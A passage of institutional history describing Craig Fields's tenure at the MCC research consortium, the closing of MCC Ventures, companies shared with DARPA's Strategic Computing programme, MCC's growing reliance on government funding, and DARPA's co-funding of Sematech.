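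Fields resigned in March 1994, after members had begun to complain that good researchers were moving to the ventures and that managers cared more about the ventures than about the main projects. His successor, John McRary, closed MCC Ventures. The conflict had existed from the start, although Werner (1994), in *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*, called the resignation a surprise. At DARPA, Fields could back any promising company because the agency had no shareholders waiting for a return, whereas MCC's shareholders had paid for research that they expected to use themselves.

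### Companies in both efforts

Some companies took part in both programmes. Martin Marietta, which built DARPA's self-driving land vehicle, was an early shareholder in MCC. Lockheed led one of the teams on the Pilot's Associate, and General Electric held one of Ohlander's first expert-system contracts. Both companies also belonged to MCC for a time.

The overlap did not go much further. Texas Instruments, which brought together the speech research for the Pilot's Associate, had refused to join MCC for fear of antitrust trouble. AT&T, which built a parallel computer with some of DARPA's money, also stayed out of MCC. Even a company that took part in both programs could do so without the two being closely connected. Martin Marietta was paid to build a vehicle to DARPA's requirements, while it paid MCC for research that it then had to find a use for.

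### Public money at MCC, and Sematech

MCC began with only private money, and many of its founders distrusted government funds. By late 1990 about 11 per cent of its income came from agencies such as DARPA, the Air Force, NASA and the National Security Agency. MCC gave Fields the job of raising more. This was awkward where DARPA was concerned, because he had been its director a few months earlier. Around 1994 Texas Monthly put the government's share at almost 40 per cent. MCC had to compete for all the government money except the membership fees that a few agencies paid.

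MCC came to rely more on public funding partly because member companies had left. Government money made up 40 per cent of its $40 million budget, or $16 million, and replaced some of what the departed members had paid. Companies provided the remaining $24 million or so, roughly a third of what MCC took in at its peak.

DARPA was moving towards industry over the same years. In May 1983 Kahn planned to reserve only 25 to 30 per cent of Strategic Computing's money for universities and most of the rest for companies. The agency then agreed to help pay for Sematech, the chip-manufacturing consortium in Austin. Companies and the government each paid half, and by 1990 DARPA was contributing $100 million a year. The White House tolerated this spending, though it was 25 times the Gazelle investment, because Sematech helped a whole industry rather than a single firm.

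Sematech therefore had MCC's membership and DARPA's money, but a narrower job than either MCC or Strategic Computing. Its members all made chips and wanted better ways of making them. Fields recalled a "slow, confused start" followed by a great deal of good work, though he was not entirely impartial, since his agency paid half the costs. Texas Monthly also called the consortium a success.

Sematech also did better than MCC at getting member companies to lend it their staff. Fields thought nothing mattered more to technology transfer at DARPA than the officers who came for a few years and took the technology back to their services "in their heads". McRary thought Sematech used borrowed staff "quite well", and in 1994 he planned to try the idea again at MCC.
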